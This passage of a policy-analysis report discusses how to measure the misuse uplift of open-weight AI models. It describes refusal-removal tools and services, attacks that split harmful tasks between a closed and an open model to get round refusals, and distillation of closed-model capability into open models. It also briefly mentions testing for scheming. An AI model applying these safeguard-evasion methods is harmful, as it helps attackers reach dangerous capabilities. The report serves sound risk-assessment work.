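Most of these modifications only remove refusals, which was already cheap, so downloading one mainly spares the user from needing the skill to do it. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that determined criminals could remove the safeguards themselves, but that offering such models to everyone is another matter. The counts do not show whether people also share modifications that cost thousands of dollars to develop. If someone published one, it could spread through the same channels.

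Modified versions can also appear quickly. *AI安全擔憂之際 Abliteration反其道推「不說不」模型* (2026), a report by the Taiwanese news outlet 商傳媒, describes a start-up that marketed a version of GLM-5.3 without refusals within about a month of the original's release. The company said this version kept the original's reasoning and programming abilities. 10a Labs describes a service that runs models without refusals for customers and charges from $0.20 per million input tokens. Because the seller pays for the hardware, such services weaken Tse and colleagues' argument that the largest open-weight models are mainly a danger in the hands of well-resourced actors.

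How easily people can install a model seems to matter more than how many models exist. 10a Labs also counted new applications built on models without refusals on the code-sharing site GitHub, and found that they rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 by late 2025. The rise began before the largest increase in the supply of models and coincided with the growth of a service that installs a model with one command. The timing does not prove the cause, but 43% of the applications mentioned that service in their instructions, while 14% mentioned downloading directly from Hugging Face.

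Taking models down has had limited effect. Stokel-Walker reports that in early October Hugging Face removed a version of GLM-5.3 that its creator had marketed for cyberattacks, but left up another modified version by the same person. One of the three most active accounts in 10a Labs' study, which had 936 copies, later disappeared from the site, but copies of its models remained elsewhere.

If a program may use the internet, it can download a modified model that someone else has shared, using a web address of 60 characters, or 480 bits. The program's length then depends on what other people have published and hardly at all on what the original weights contain.

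### Costs that fall after release

A developer's pre-release estimate of how hard it is to recover an unsafe capability applies only to that date, because methods improve while the published weights stay the same. The skill required can fall quickly, as it did for removing refusals. According to 10a Labs, this took a working knowledge of a model's internals until late 2025, when a free tool reduced it to one command. Output rose from about 89 original models a month to about 338, and the number of people or groups producing them grew from roughly 640 to more than 1,055. The tool accounted for a little over half of the new models, but the rest still came to about 150 a month, more than the earlier total, so other causes must have contributed to the increase.

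The tool required no new scientific discovery. It let people use a method that researchers had published in 2024 without having to understand it. If a developer had tested its model in early 2025 and concluded that only specialists could remove the refusals, that conclusion would have been out of date within a year.

### Reporting bits, computing and score together

An evaluator can avoid most of these problems by reporting the figures separately. Here are four invented ways to score 80% on the Fortran exercises, in the version that comes with tests:

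| Method | Bits to add | Cost of finding it | Computing per exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Try every text until one passes, without a model | 2,000 | $0 | Up to 2^800 attempts |
| Use a prompt chosen after a long search | 4,500 | $5,000 | Seconds |
| Train the model on 300 examples | 8,800 | $10 | Seconds |
| Download a copy that someone else has modified | 480 | $0 | Seconds |

Ranking the attacks by bits alone would put brute force above training, although only training is practical. It would also put the prompt above training, although the prompt costs 500 times as much to find. Once somebody has published a modified copy, downloading it is better than training or searching for a prompt. All four rows apply only to a score of 80%.

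A useful report would therefore give the program's length, the computing it needs, the score it reaches, the cost of finding it and the date of the test. For the Fortran model, the developer might write that, as of 5 December 2026, the cheapest known way to reach 80% took 8,800 bits and $10 of computing, and that nobody had published a modified copy. If someone uploaded one the next day, the developer would have to replace the $10 with the cost of downloading it.

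## What attackers already have

Vergara-Browne and colleagues calculate how much information a model holds about a task by comparing it with having no model. Attackers already have search engines, textbooks, software and other AI models, including every open-weight model published so far. A new release helps them only if it adds to these, so a developer that wants to rule out uplift has to compare its model with what attackers can already use.

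### Marginal information

Let W stand for everything an attacker can already use. A model's marginal information is the number of bits it saves someone who has W:

marginal information = C(T_δ | W) − C(T_δ | W, θ)

Vergara-Browne and colleagues define I(T_δ; θ), which is this quantity when W is empty. They do not define the general version, which follows from letting both programs use W.

Including W avoids counting free material as something the attacker has to supply. If W includes the web, a program that needs a Fortran manual can contain the manual's location instead of its text. Identifying one document among a trillion takes only about 40 bits, since 2^40 is roughly a trillion.

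Marginal information is also somewhat easier to estimate than I, because the evaluator does not have to find a program that works without any pretrained model. The evaluator can adapt the best model already available, then try the same methods on the new one. The result is still a difference between two upper limits.

A model can have a very high I and no marginal information. Suppose another company uploads an identical copy of the invented model that supplies 79.2 billion of the 80 billion bits a task requires. The copy's I is also 79.2 billion bits, but it adds nothing for anyone who can download the original. A developer that judged the copy by I would withhold it even though releasing it would change nothing.

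More generally, marginal information cannot exceed the length of the shortest program that produces the new weights from W, apart from a small constant. If a new model consists of a public model and a 35-megabyte adapter, the new model can save at most about 280 million bits on any task. A developer can prove this limit without testing the model.

A low I can mislead in the opposite direction. The one-time pad, an old method of encryption, shows how. The sender makes a key by tossing a coin for every bit of the message, then flips each message bit where the key has a 1:

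| | |
|---|---|
| Message | 1 0 1 1 0 0 1 0 |
| Key | 0 1 1 0 1 1 0 0 |
| Encrypted file | 1 1 0 1 1 1 1 0 |

Flipping the same bits again restores the message. Someone who has only the encrypted file can learn nothing about the message except its length, because every possible message has a key that would have produced the same file. Someone who has only the key learns nothing about what the message says, because the key is a record of coin tosses.

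Suppose the task is to print a one-megabyte message that has no shorter description. Without the encrypted file or the key, the shortest program that does this is about 8 million bits long, and with only one of them it is almost certainly about the same length. With both, a few hundred bits are enough. The encrypted file therefore has an I of about zero, so by the test Vergara-Browne and colleagues propose, publishing it would not make the task easier. But if the key is already public, the encrypted file's marginal information is nearly 8 million bits, essentially the whole message.

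Whichever file is published second gets the blame. If the encrypted file comes out first, it adds no danger that day, and the key adds all of it later. The encrypted file's publisher could have checked it carefully and correctly found no danger, and still be unable to take it back.

The one-time pad example is a counterexample to the claim that, for any model, a low I means no uplift. Two developers would not produce such a pair of models by accident, but models can also complement each other in less extreme ways.

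### Models that achieve more together

A capable closed model may refuse harmful requests, while a weaker open-weight model complies but does the work badly. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024), in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, tested how an attacker can combine the two. The attacker uses the capable model for the difficult parts of a task that look harmless and the weaker model for the easy part that is harmful, and so never has to get round the capable model's safeguards.

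In one experiment, models had to write working programs with a particular security flaw. The table shows how often open-weight models succeeded alone and in combination with Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, which scored zero by itself. The scores for single models include attempts that split the task into parts but gave every part to the same model.

| Open-weight model | Best score alone | Score with Claude 3 Opus | Gain in points |
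|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.0% | 10.0% | 10.0 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.0% | 4.0% | 4.0 |
| Llama 2 70B | 3.3% | 42.7% | 39.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 24.3% | 49.7% | 25.4 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 25.3% | 31.3% | 6.0 |

Claude 3 Opus added 4 to 39 points, depending on which other model the attacker had. An evaluator who tested it alone would have found no contribution.

AI models wrote the exercises and graded the answers, so the exact percentages are uncertain, though Jones and colleagues argue that a jump from 3% to 43% is too large for this to explain. The scores do not show that either model had an I near zero. Refusal training barely changes I, so Claude's weights probably held much of the necessary information, but an attacker who can only send Claude prompts cannot use the weights freely. The experiment resembles the one-time pad in that an attacker can achieve much more with both parts than with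 either one alone.

Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, turned this comparison into a measure:

misuse uplift = success rate with the strong model's help − success rate of the weak model alone

Researchers used 50 biology questions to test an attack that divides work between a weak open-weight model and a strong closed one. When asked directly, OpenAI's GPT-5 answered only 1.3% of the questions correctly, mostly because it refused. When the weak model split the questions into harmless-looking parts for GPT-5 to answer, the success rate rose to 50.6%.

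Brown and colleagues selected questions that weak models usually got wrong, so the result does not show how much a strong model would help with a typical harmful task. They did this because a web search or a weak model without refusals is already enough to do well on many existing safety tests, and any new model would appear to add nothing on them.

An attacker can also transfer some of a closed model's ability to an open-weight one and then stop using the closed model. Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs*, took open-weight models without refusals and fine-tuned them on a safeguarded closed model's answers to harmless chemistry questions. They then tested the models on eight hazardous chemistry tasks and calculated:

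share of gap recovered = (score after fine-tuning − score before) ÷ (closed model's score without refusals − score before)

If an open-weight model wrote working Fortran 20% of the time and a closed model 80%, fine-tuning that raised the open-weight model to 44% would recover 24 of the 60 points, or 40% of the gap. In the real experiment, Llama 3.3 70B recovered 38.8% of the gap to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Llama 3.1 8B recovered 24.7%. Fine-tuning on chemistry textbooks or on the open-weight models' own answers helped little or made the models worse, so the closed model contributed something the attacker could not easily get from those sources.

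Safeguards on the closed model still helped. In a separate comparison, training on harmful answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet recovered 50.9% of the gap, compared with 33.7% for harmless ones. But training the same Llama model on harmless answers from a newer model, Claude 4 Opus, recovered 71.1% of the original gap, so progress in closed models more than offset the effect of the safeguards.

The grading is the main weakness of these results. An AI model judged which of two answers was better, and it agreed with human experts 88% of the time. But it lowered the score for only about half of the mistakes the researchers planted, and one mistake can make a chemical procedure useless. Kaunismaa and colleagues also leave open whether the method would work in fields such as biology that may depend more on specialist knowledge.

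The result means that when another company improves a closed model, a published open-weight model's capability ceiling can rise, making it more useful to an attacker, as happened with Llama. The marginal information the old model provides could therefore increase, but it could also decrease if better open-weight models make the old one redundant.

### Marginal risk as a standard for release

Many people in the debate over open weights already judge releases by how much risk they add. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) define marginal risk as the additional risk to society from open-weight models compared with closed models, existing technology or another relevant baseline. To assess it, they first identify a specific threat and the people behind it. They then examine the risk and defences that would exist without open models, the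 evidence that open models add to the risk, how easily society could defend itself against the added risk, and their own assumptions.

The standard can lead to different conclusions for different threats. For fake intimate images, Kapoor and colleagues found a considerable marginal risk, because adapting an open-weight image model to depict a particular person was far easier than making such images with older software. For automated searches for software flaws, they judged the marginal risk low because attackers already had tools for this, defenders could use open-weight models too, and there was no known case of attackers succeeding with them.

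That judgement was made in February 2024 on the assumption that the balance between attack and defence would not change dramatically as models improved. It is weak evidence about a model like Kimi K3.1 Pro, which can exploit most of the flaws in its developer's test. Kapoor and colleagues expected marginal risk to change with capabilities. They also note that their framework does not weigh a release's benefits against its risks or cover unforeseen dangers.

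The US government adopted the same approach in July 2024, in a report by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the Department of Commerce. NTIA counts a risk as marginal only if it is greater for models with open weights than for closed ones, greater than the risk from other technology such as search engines, and greater than the risk from open weights already in circulation. Organizations including Meta, Microsoft, Mozilla and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security had recommended focusing on marginal risk.

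NTIA's reason was that the government should not restrict open-weight models more heavily than alternatives with a similar balance of risks and benefits. It added that the existence of unsafe systems does not make it wise to publish another. It also acknowledged that researchers mostly study models after their release, so evidence for restricting one may arrive too late.

AI companies use the idea too. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found that at least six of the 13 organisations with published safety frameworks referred, explicitly or implicitly, to risk compared with competitors' models. OpenAI's framework, for instance, allowed the company to relax its safeguards if a competitor released a similarly dangerous model with weaker safeguards, provided doing so did not meaningfully increase overall risk.

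Williams and colleagues list conditions under which another risky model would not change the overall risk of misuse. Attackers would have to know about the existing model, be able to switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using both. Citing Jones and colleagues, Williams and colleagues consider the last condition unlikely to hold.

These conditions also affect what belongs in W. W should exclude a model that can already do a task if most attackers have never heard of it or cannot run it. An evaluator who includes such a model will find that a popular new model adds nothing, even though it adds a great deal for most attackers.

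### Small steps from a rising baseline

Critics object that each release can look harmless compared with the previous one while the total danger keeps growing. Marginal information makes this problem easy to see, because the savings from successive releases add up exactly. Suppose, using invented figures, that a harmful task takes a million bits with the tools of 2023, and that developers have agreed to publish only models that save fewer than 100,000 bits compared with what is already public.

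| Latest release | Bits left to add | Saving compared with the previous release | Saving compared with 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000,000 | | |
| First | 910,000 | 90,000 | 90,000 |
| Fifth | 550,000 | 90,000 | 450,000 |
| Tenth | 100,000 | 90,000 | 900,000 |

Each release stays within the limit, but together the releases remove nine-tenths of what the attacker had to supply. A stricter limit would not solve the problem, because developers could publish more often. The essay *marginal risk is bs* makes this argument about risk and adds that the number of developers matters. If ten companies each increase the risk by 1% in a month, the total risk rises by about 10%.

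*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) says that comparing a new model with other available models can be useful, but that making open-weight releases depend on a comparison with earlier releases is bad policy. Older industries have fixed limits. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), the UK treats a yearly risk of death from a nuclear plant as unacceptable above one in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below one in a million. These limits do not depend on how dangerous other plants are. OpenAI's comparison of gpt-oss with existing open-weight models had no fixed limit, and Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* describes it as based on a moving target.

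Defenders of the standard can reply that a developer controls only its own release. Nobody can recall the first nine models in the table, so stopping the tenth would leave attackers with 190,000 bits to add rather than a million. A comparison with 2023 would therefore overstate what the developer could prevent. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) also considers marginal risk usually the better measure where AI adds to an existing danger such as cyberattacks, as long as developers state the increase in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks means far more deaths than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

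This reply is right about a single decision, but each release also makes the next one easier to justify. Suppose an eleventh model would leave attackers only 10,000 bits to add. If the tenth model is public, the eleventh saves them 90,000 bits and passes, but if the tenth developer had held back, it would save them 180,000 bits and fail.

Another argument for releasing models that trail the best closed ones is that people have had time to study the dangers. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* describes the risks behind the frontier as increasingly well understood, whereas a model at the frontier may bring unfamiliar ones. Surprises are therefore less likely with trailing models, though the risks they do pose could still be large.

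Developers can make both comparisons. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* found that companies were inconsistent about whether they compared a new model with a world without modern AI or with the most dangerous models already available. It recommends that they state which baseline they use and be ready to reduce total risk by the time it becomes unacceptable. Reporting the last two columns in the table would show what one release changes and how far the baseline has moved, though someone would still have to set a limit on total risk.

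### The date and the attacker

The gap between open-weight and closed models is one measure of how quickly the baseline moves. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, estimated that recent open-weight models performed about as well in computer security as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. For models released between January and September 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

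The range reflects different kinds of test. On 70 short tasks, the Chinese model GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. On a simulated 32-step attack against a company network, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI treats the longer test as weaker evidence because it had few networks of this kind, and they had no active defenders. AISI also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models, so the true gap may be slightly smaller.

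AISI regards the gap as time for defenders to prepare using the best closed models. How much GLM-5.2 added for an attacker in June 2026 depended on which models the attacker could already use. It added little capability on the short tasks for someone who had bypassed the safeguards on Opus 4.6, but someone limited to open-weight models gained the whole improvement over the previous best open-weight model. Now that Kimi K3.1 Pro and GLM-5.3 are available, GLM-5.2 probably adds little for anyone who can run them.

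A model that adds no capability can still make an attack cheaper, and measures of marginal information do not count that saving. At the developers' advertised prices, a long run on the simulated network cost about $85 with either Opus model and an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2.

Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, models how the effect of a release varies between groups. If a developer withholds a model, each group may still obtain a substitute by building one, stealing one, or waiting for a competitor's release. For a group that finds substitutes at a rate of λ per year, the capability that immediate release adds at a date t years later is on average:

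added capability = q × e^(−λt)

Here q is how useful the model is to the group, and e^(−λt) is the chance that the group would still have no substitute. The table uses Commey's illustrative rates and treats the model as equally useful to everyone, so 100% means its full usefulness.

| Group | Average wait for a substitute | Added capability after one year | Added capability after three years |
|---|---|---|---|
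| Sophisticated attackers | 1.05 years | 39% | 6% |
| Defenders | 1.43 years | 50% | 12% |
| Opportunistic attackers with almost no other access | Very long | About 100% | About 100% |

Releasing a model adds no capability, even at first, for a state that already has an equivalent one, so withholding it mainly deprives defenders. Opportunists, however, get nearly all of the capability from the release. A developer that says its model adds nothing therefore has to specify which attackers it means and by what date.

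The ranking in the table depends on who finds substitutes faster. In another of Commey's examples, defenders find them much faster than sophisticated attackers do. After a year, release has added 82% of the model's usefulness to the attackers and 22% to the defenders. Commey then compared four policies across 2,048 combinations of assumptions, including how much harm opportunists do and how well defenders use the model. Immediate release with safeguards came out best in 43.6% of the combinations, early access for selected defenders followed by release in 31.3%, controlled access in 18.3%, and release with minimal restrictions in 6.8%.

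These percentages depend on the ranges Commey assumed, so they are not the chances that each policy is right. Controlled access came out best in 7.7% of cases when he narrowed the ranges and in 32.3% when he widened them. Measuring how long each group would take to find a substitute would narrow the disagreement about what a release adds, but the choice of policy would still depend on how much harm or protection each group produces with the model.

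## From a test score to real harm

Almost every test of a dangerous capability uses a proxy task, a safer exercise that evaluators expect to track the harmful one. Because the proxy may differ from the real harm, an evaluator could measure exactly how much a model helps a particular attacker with it and still misjudge the danger. The developer will worry too much if the model does well on the proxy but nobody could turn its answers into harm. A developer may also publish the weights in the mistaken belief that this is safe, because the model did badly on the proxy but helps with something the proxy leaves out.

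### Why evaluators use stand-ins

Evaluators cannot test whether a model helps people make a biological weapon by having them try to make one, because the attempt would endanger the public and international treaties ban the development of such weapons. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, instead had experts grade written plans that nobody carried out. Other evaluators use harmless materials. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, describes a test in which OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had to modify the DNA of three benign organisms in a simulated laboratory.

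Realistic tests also take time. In 2025 the research organisation Active Site ran a trial in which novices worked in a real laboratory. METR (2026), one of whose researchers helped run it, estimates that the trial cost $1.9 million, less than one leading biology benchmark. But the trial took four people over a year, and AI companies released four new frontier models while the participants were at work. A company usually has days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it.

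METR therefore proposes running such trials about twice a year and using them to check the quicker tests. The proposal depends on a company being able to tighten its safeguards if a later trial gives a worrying result, so it does not cover releases that nobody can roll back, such as open weights.

Quick tests leave out much of what an attacker has to do. Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, asked seven open-weight and closed models to choose suitable software for biological research. Many scored about 80% when the question named a function, such as designing a protein. All seven did worse when they had to make the same kind of choice within a realistic project, and refusals did not explain the whole drop. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* notes that laboratory work also involves failed experiments,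 ambiguous images and conflicting observations, which tests built from the tidy figures in scientific papers may miss.

An attacker also needs materials, equipment, manual skill, the patience to continue after months of failure, and a way to avoid attracting attention, none of which a multiple-choice test measures.

### When help with one step matters

Most serious harms require several things to go right. If the steps are independent, the overall chance of success is the product of the chances for each step:

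P = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄ × p₅

Suppose three people each want to produce a local weather forecast with a Fortran program, and the Fortran model helps only with writing the program. All the figures are invented.

| Step | Beginner with good support | Beginner without a powerful computer | Experienced programmer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write the program | 10% → 90% | 10% → 90% | 90% → 99% |
| Obtain the weather data | 90% | 90% | 50% |
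| Get time on a powerful computer | 90% | 1% | 50% |
| Recover from crashes | 90% | 90% | 50% |
| Interpret the results | 90% | 90% | 50% |
| Whole project | 6.6% → 59% | 0.07% → 0.66% | 5.6% → 6.2% |

The model makes each beginner nine times as likely to succeed. The first goes from probably failing to probably succeeding. The second still fails more than 99 times in 100, because the model doesn't supply the missing computer. The experienced programmer gains little because programming wasn't the obstacle. A test of Fortran alone would not show the difference between the two beginners.

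Small amounts of help can also compound across steps. If someone has a 50% chance of completing each of the five steps, the whole project succeeds 3.1% of the time. Raising the chance at every step to 60% brings that to 7.8%, two and a half times as high, although a test of any single step would show a gain of ten percentage points.

In practice, the steps are not independent. A patient person can retry a failed step, but someone arrested at step two cannot try again. People who might cause harm also differ in how much help they need. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters associated a hypothetical fivefold uplift in a laboratory trial with only a twofold rise in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. The two figures are consistent if, for example, novices account for a quarter of the original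 risk and only their share rises fivefold, since 0.75 + 5 × 0.25 = 2.

### Novices in a laboratory

Trials with people come closer to measuring uplift than a model's test score does, because participants have to understand the advice and act on it. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of the Active Site trial, which gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to complete five tasks. The tasks resembled the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless stand-in. The trial randomly assigned 76 participants to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The companies' safety classifiers, which block dangerous requests, were off. Participants worked alone, were told only the goal of each task,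 and had to choose their own materials from an inventory.

Four of the 77 people with AI models completed the three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with models cutting the success rate by three-quarters or more than doubling it.

The models seemed more useful for parts of the work. In the cell culture task, which required keeping human cells alive, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, against 55.3% of the internet group. That difference just missed statistical significance, though it was significant among people who attended nearly every session. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. In an analysis devised after the trial, Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that access to an AI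 model multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42. The 95% credible interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so if their statistical model is right, there is a 95% probability that the true value is in that range.

Specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted that 27% of the AI group and 12% of the internet group would complete the core tasks, but fewer did in both groups. Because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. It is therefore good evidence against a huge effect in mid-2025 but weak evidence against a moderate one. The trial also did not test some of the hardest problems an attacker would face, because Active Site supplied the laboratory and the materials.

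A lack of hands-on skill looked like the main obstacle. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because videos show good technique. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed the chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks and found another obstacle. In one task, participants first had to choose the right components and method, which they could do entirely at a computer, and then do the practical work. According to the original records, 56 people in the AI group requested the right components. Only 12 completed the task, so nearly four in five appeared to fail at the practical stage.

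The notebooks showed that only 29 had used the right components with the right method. Twelve of those 29 succeeded (41%), so the practical work may have been about half as hard as it had seemed. Some of the others might have failed at the lab work even with the right components and method. Still, the models often gave wrong advice, and Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the consequential mistakes. A repeat of the trial might therefore find more uplift even if novices were no better at lab work.

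"Hands-on skill" also covers abilities that take very different amounts of time to learn. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) estimate in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that basic techniques take days to learn with supervision or weeks without, while diagnosing an unfamiliar failure takes years of experience. They argue that the simplest route to biological misuse needs only the basic skills. The trial partly supports this, because more than half of the internet group taught themselves to keep cells alive. But 144 of the 153 participants did not complete the core tasks, even though they had a well-equipped laboratory and did not have to work in secret.

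### Novices at a computer

A second study, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), found a much larger effect. It gave 57 novices computer-based biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. The problems came from eight sets, ranging from multiple-choice questions to programming. Some participants could use several leading AI models of mid-2025, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. The others had only the internet.

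Access to models raised accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%. Zhang and colleagues describe this as 4.16 times more accurate, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.63 to 6.87, but the figure is an odds ratio. Odds are successes divided by failures, so an accuracy of 5% is odds of 5 to 95, or 0.053. Multiplying by 4.16 gives odds of 0.219, or an accuracy of 18%, which is roughly three and a half times the original.

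On a virology test, novices with models scored 27.7%, compared with 5.1% for novices without them and 22.2% for experts using the internet. The comparison with experts is rough because they had at most 30 minutes per question. Models helped on every set of problems except a long virology exercise, for which everyone had received the key scientific paper. On the other sets, much of the benefit may have come from models finding the right source.

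The two studies can both be right. A model can often give the complete answer to a task done at a computer, but in the laboratory someone has to carry that answer out, and one mistake can undo several correct steps. Zhang and colleagues scored each problem separately, whereas the main result of the laboratory trial depended on completing three tasks.

Neither study shows what a more skilled user could get from the same models. On most of Zhang and colleagues' tests, the best model working alone beat the novices who were using models. In the laboratory study, 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture of their work for a model to examine. By contrast, OpenAI's *Measuring AI's capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025) reports that changes devised by GPT-5 made a molecular cloning procedure 79 times as efficient. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result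 as a worst case. METR notes that people may take months to build tools that make a model more useful, time that attackers have once the weights are public.

### Grading plans instead of carrying them out

The study by Gupta and colleagues, most of them at Amazon, is larger and covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. Its 527 volunteers had some scientific education but were not experts. One group wrote plans with internet access alone, a second wrote them with an unreleased AI model, and a third wrote them without the model and then revised them with it. Experts scored each stage of the plans separately, from obtaining materials to evading the authorities, without knowing which plans had involved the model.

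Gupta and colleagues counted uplift as material only if a score rose by at least a tenth of its scale, the rise was statistically significant, and both conditions held for new and revised plans. Only the radiological plans met this standard. Yet experts rated the model's instruction as expert-level in 69% of chemical cases and 68% of radiological ones, so measuring the quality of the advice alone would not have revealed the difference in what people achieved with it.

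The demanding definition makes a positive result more convincing but a negative one less so. For example, a model that greatly improved new plans but did nothing for existing ones would not meet the definition. The scores are also experts' predictions about plans, so they cannot show whether the volunteers had the skill or persistence to carry out the plans.

After the study, the developer trained the model to correct the problems found and updated its content filters. The model then passed a retest. These remedies would be much less effective for a model with published weights.

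None of these three studies set out to test an open-weight model with its safeguards removed. The laboratory trial comes closest, since its models ran without safety classifiers. But those models date from mid-2025, and attackers can probably now download a more capable model than most participants used.

### Why computer security tests are closer to the act

In computer security, an evaluator can set up an isolated machine with the same software that companies use and let a model attack it. An exploit that works there will often work on any other machine with the same version and settings. The tests of Kimi K3.1 Pro and GLM-5.3 on known flaws in real software used this method. They are still a proxy, but someone attacking that software would do much the same thing.

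Human skill also matters less. A model with access to a computer can run commands, read the errors and try again, so a novice doesn't have to carry out its advice. When it succeeds, other people can copy the program it produces, whereas everyone who wants to culture cells has to learn how.

Outside a test, an attacker still has to find a target that has not installed the latest update, avoid setting off alarms, and turn access into money or damage. But mistakes set an attacker back less than in biology, because the attacker can practise privately before approaching the target. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy* adds that defenders have to guard every way in while an attacker needs only one, and cites an early poll in which experts leaned towards attackers having the advantage in the short term.

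The two fields also differ in the evidence from outside the laboratory. Bengio and colleagues report that AI companies have found criminals and state-linked groups using AI in actual cyber operations. The evidence they report for biological weapons is less direct. In 2025, several companies added safeguards to new models because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices. A high score on a realistic hacking test is therefore a more direct warning than a high score on a biology exam.

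### Choosing the target score

Even a realistic task can mislead if the evaluator chooses the wrong target score, δ. In Vergara-Browne and colleagues' definition, a score is an average over all the inputs, and an average can hide complete success on a few of them. Suppose a model has memorised working solutions to 2% of a large set of Fortran exercises and is nearly useless for the rest. Here are some invented program lengths:

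| Target score | Bits without the model | Bits with the model | Bits saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 300,000 | 5,000 | 295,000 |
| 50% | 1,000,000 | 990,000 | 10,000 |

At a target of 50%, the model saves only 1% of the bits, so a developer might conclude that it contributes almost nothing, but at a target of 2% it supplies nearly everything needed. The lower target is the one that matters if an attacker wants the memorised solutions. A small benchmark can make a model's contribution look low at any target because its answer key is fixed, but the problem here can occur with a test of any size.

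A score of 2% can also mean that a model has a 2% chance of solving each exercise. An attacker who makes 100 independent attempts at one of them will then probably succeed:

1 − (1 − 0.02)^100 = 1 − 0.98^100 ≈ 87%

Thirty-five attempts give the second model a better than even chance of success, but repeated attempts would not help the first model with exercises whose solutions it had not memorised. Because the two models have the same average score, an evaluator has to look at results for individual exercises to distinguish them.

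The 87% chance applies only if the attacker can recognise a success, has the resources for all 100 attempts, and does not give up or get caught. The model must also not keep making the same mistake. If repeated mistakes made 100 attempts worth only 10 independent ones, the chance would fall to 18%. These conditions are more realistic for attacks on software that someone can test at home than for laboratory work, where one attempt can take weeks.

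The same arithmetic applies when many people try once each. If 100 people each have an independent 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 63%. If a model raises each person's chance to 2%, the chance that at least one succeeds rises to 87%. Publishing weights could increase both the number of people who try and each person's chance of success.

A trial would have great difficulty detecting a rise in the success rate from 1% to 2%. In a group of 77 people, that is a rise from 0.8 successes to 1.5 on average. An evaluator can learn more about rare successes by running the model thousands of times on a task that a computer can check, but in biology that usually means returning to a proxy for the real task.

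A developer should therefore base δ on the lowest attacker success rate at which the harm would matter. It can test the most dangerous cases separately, so that easy or irrelevant ones do not dilute the average. It can also count a case as solved if any of a stated number of attempts succeeds. That number should reflect how many attempts a real attacker could make and check.

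## How release decisions have used these measurements

In 2026, developers deciding whether to publish a model's weights relied mainly on how well the model performed dangerous tasks in the form they planned to release, and how it compared with models people could already use. Some also retrained their model to see how dangerous it could become, as OpenAI had done with gpt-oss. No developer appears to have based a release decision on the number of bits an attacker would need to add.

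### Inkling

By the end of July 2026, Thinking Machines had released two open-weight models, Inkling and Inkling-Small. The company tested the models' knowledge of weapons and computer attacks, and whether they could apply it in realistic settings. It also tested them with openly harmful requests and with pairs of similar-looking harmful and harmless prompts, in 17 languages and in text, images and sound. The pairs show whether a model refuses only harmful requests or also harmless ones that resemble them. Both models' results were similar to those of other open-weight models.

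Four outside organisations tested Inkling before its release. FAR.AI tried to draw out dangerous capabilities in computer security and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Apollo Research looked for scheming, sabotage and signs that the model detected it was being tested. Scale AI looked for breaches of the developer's rules for the model, and Handshake AI examined how it responded to vulnerable users, such as people at risk of harming themselves.

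Thinking Machines also ran a fine-tuning study to estimate the models' worst-case capabilities. Most of the other tests measured the models as released. From all three kinds of test, the company concluded that Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models.

Thinking Machines calls a finding that a model does not advance dangerous capabilities "important but not sufficient". It also considered whether Inkling might make an existing capability easier to use, because the model handles images and sound and is easy to customise. A capability ceiling cannot answer that question. Two models might have the same ceiling, each solving 60% of a set of laboratory problems after fine-tuning, but if only one can examine a photograph of a failed experiment, it may help a beginner far more.

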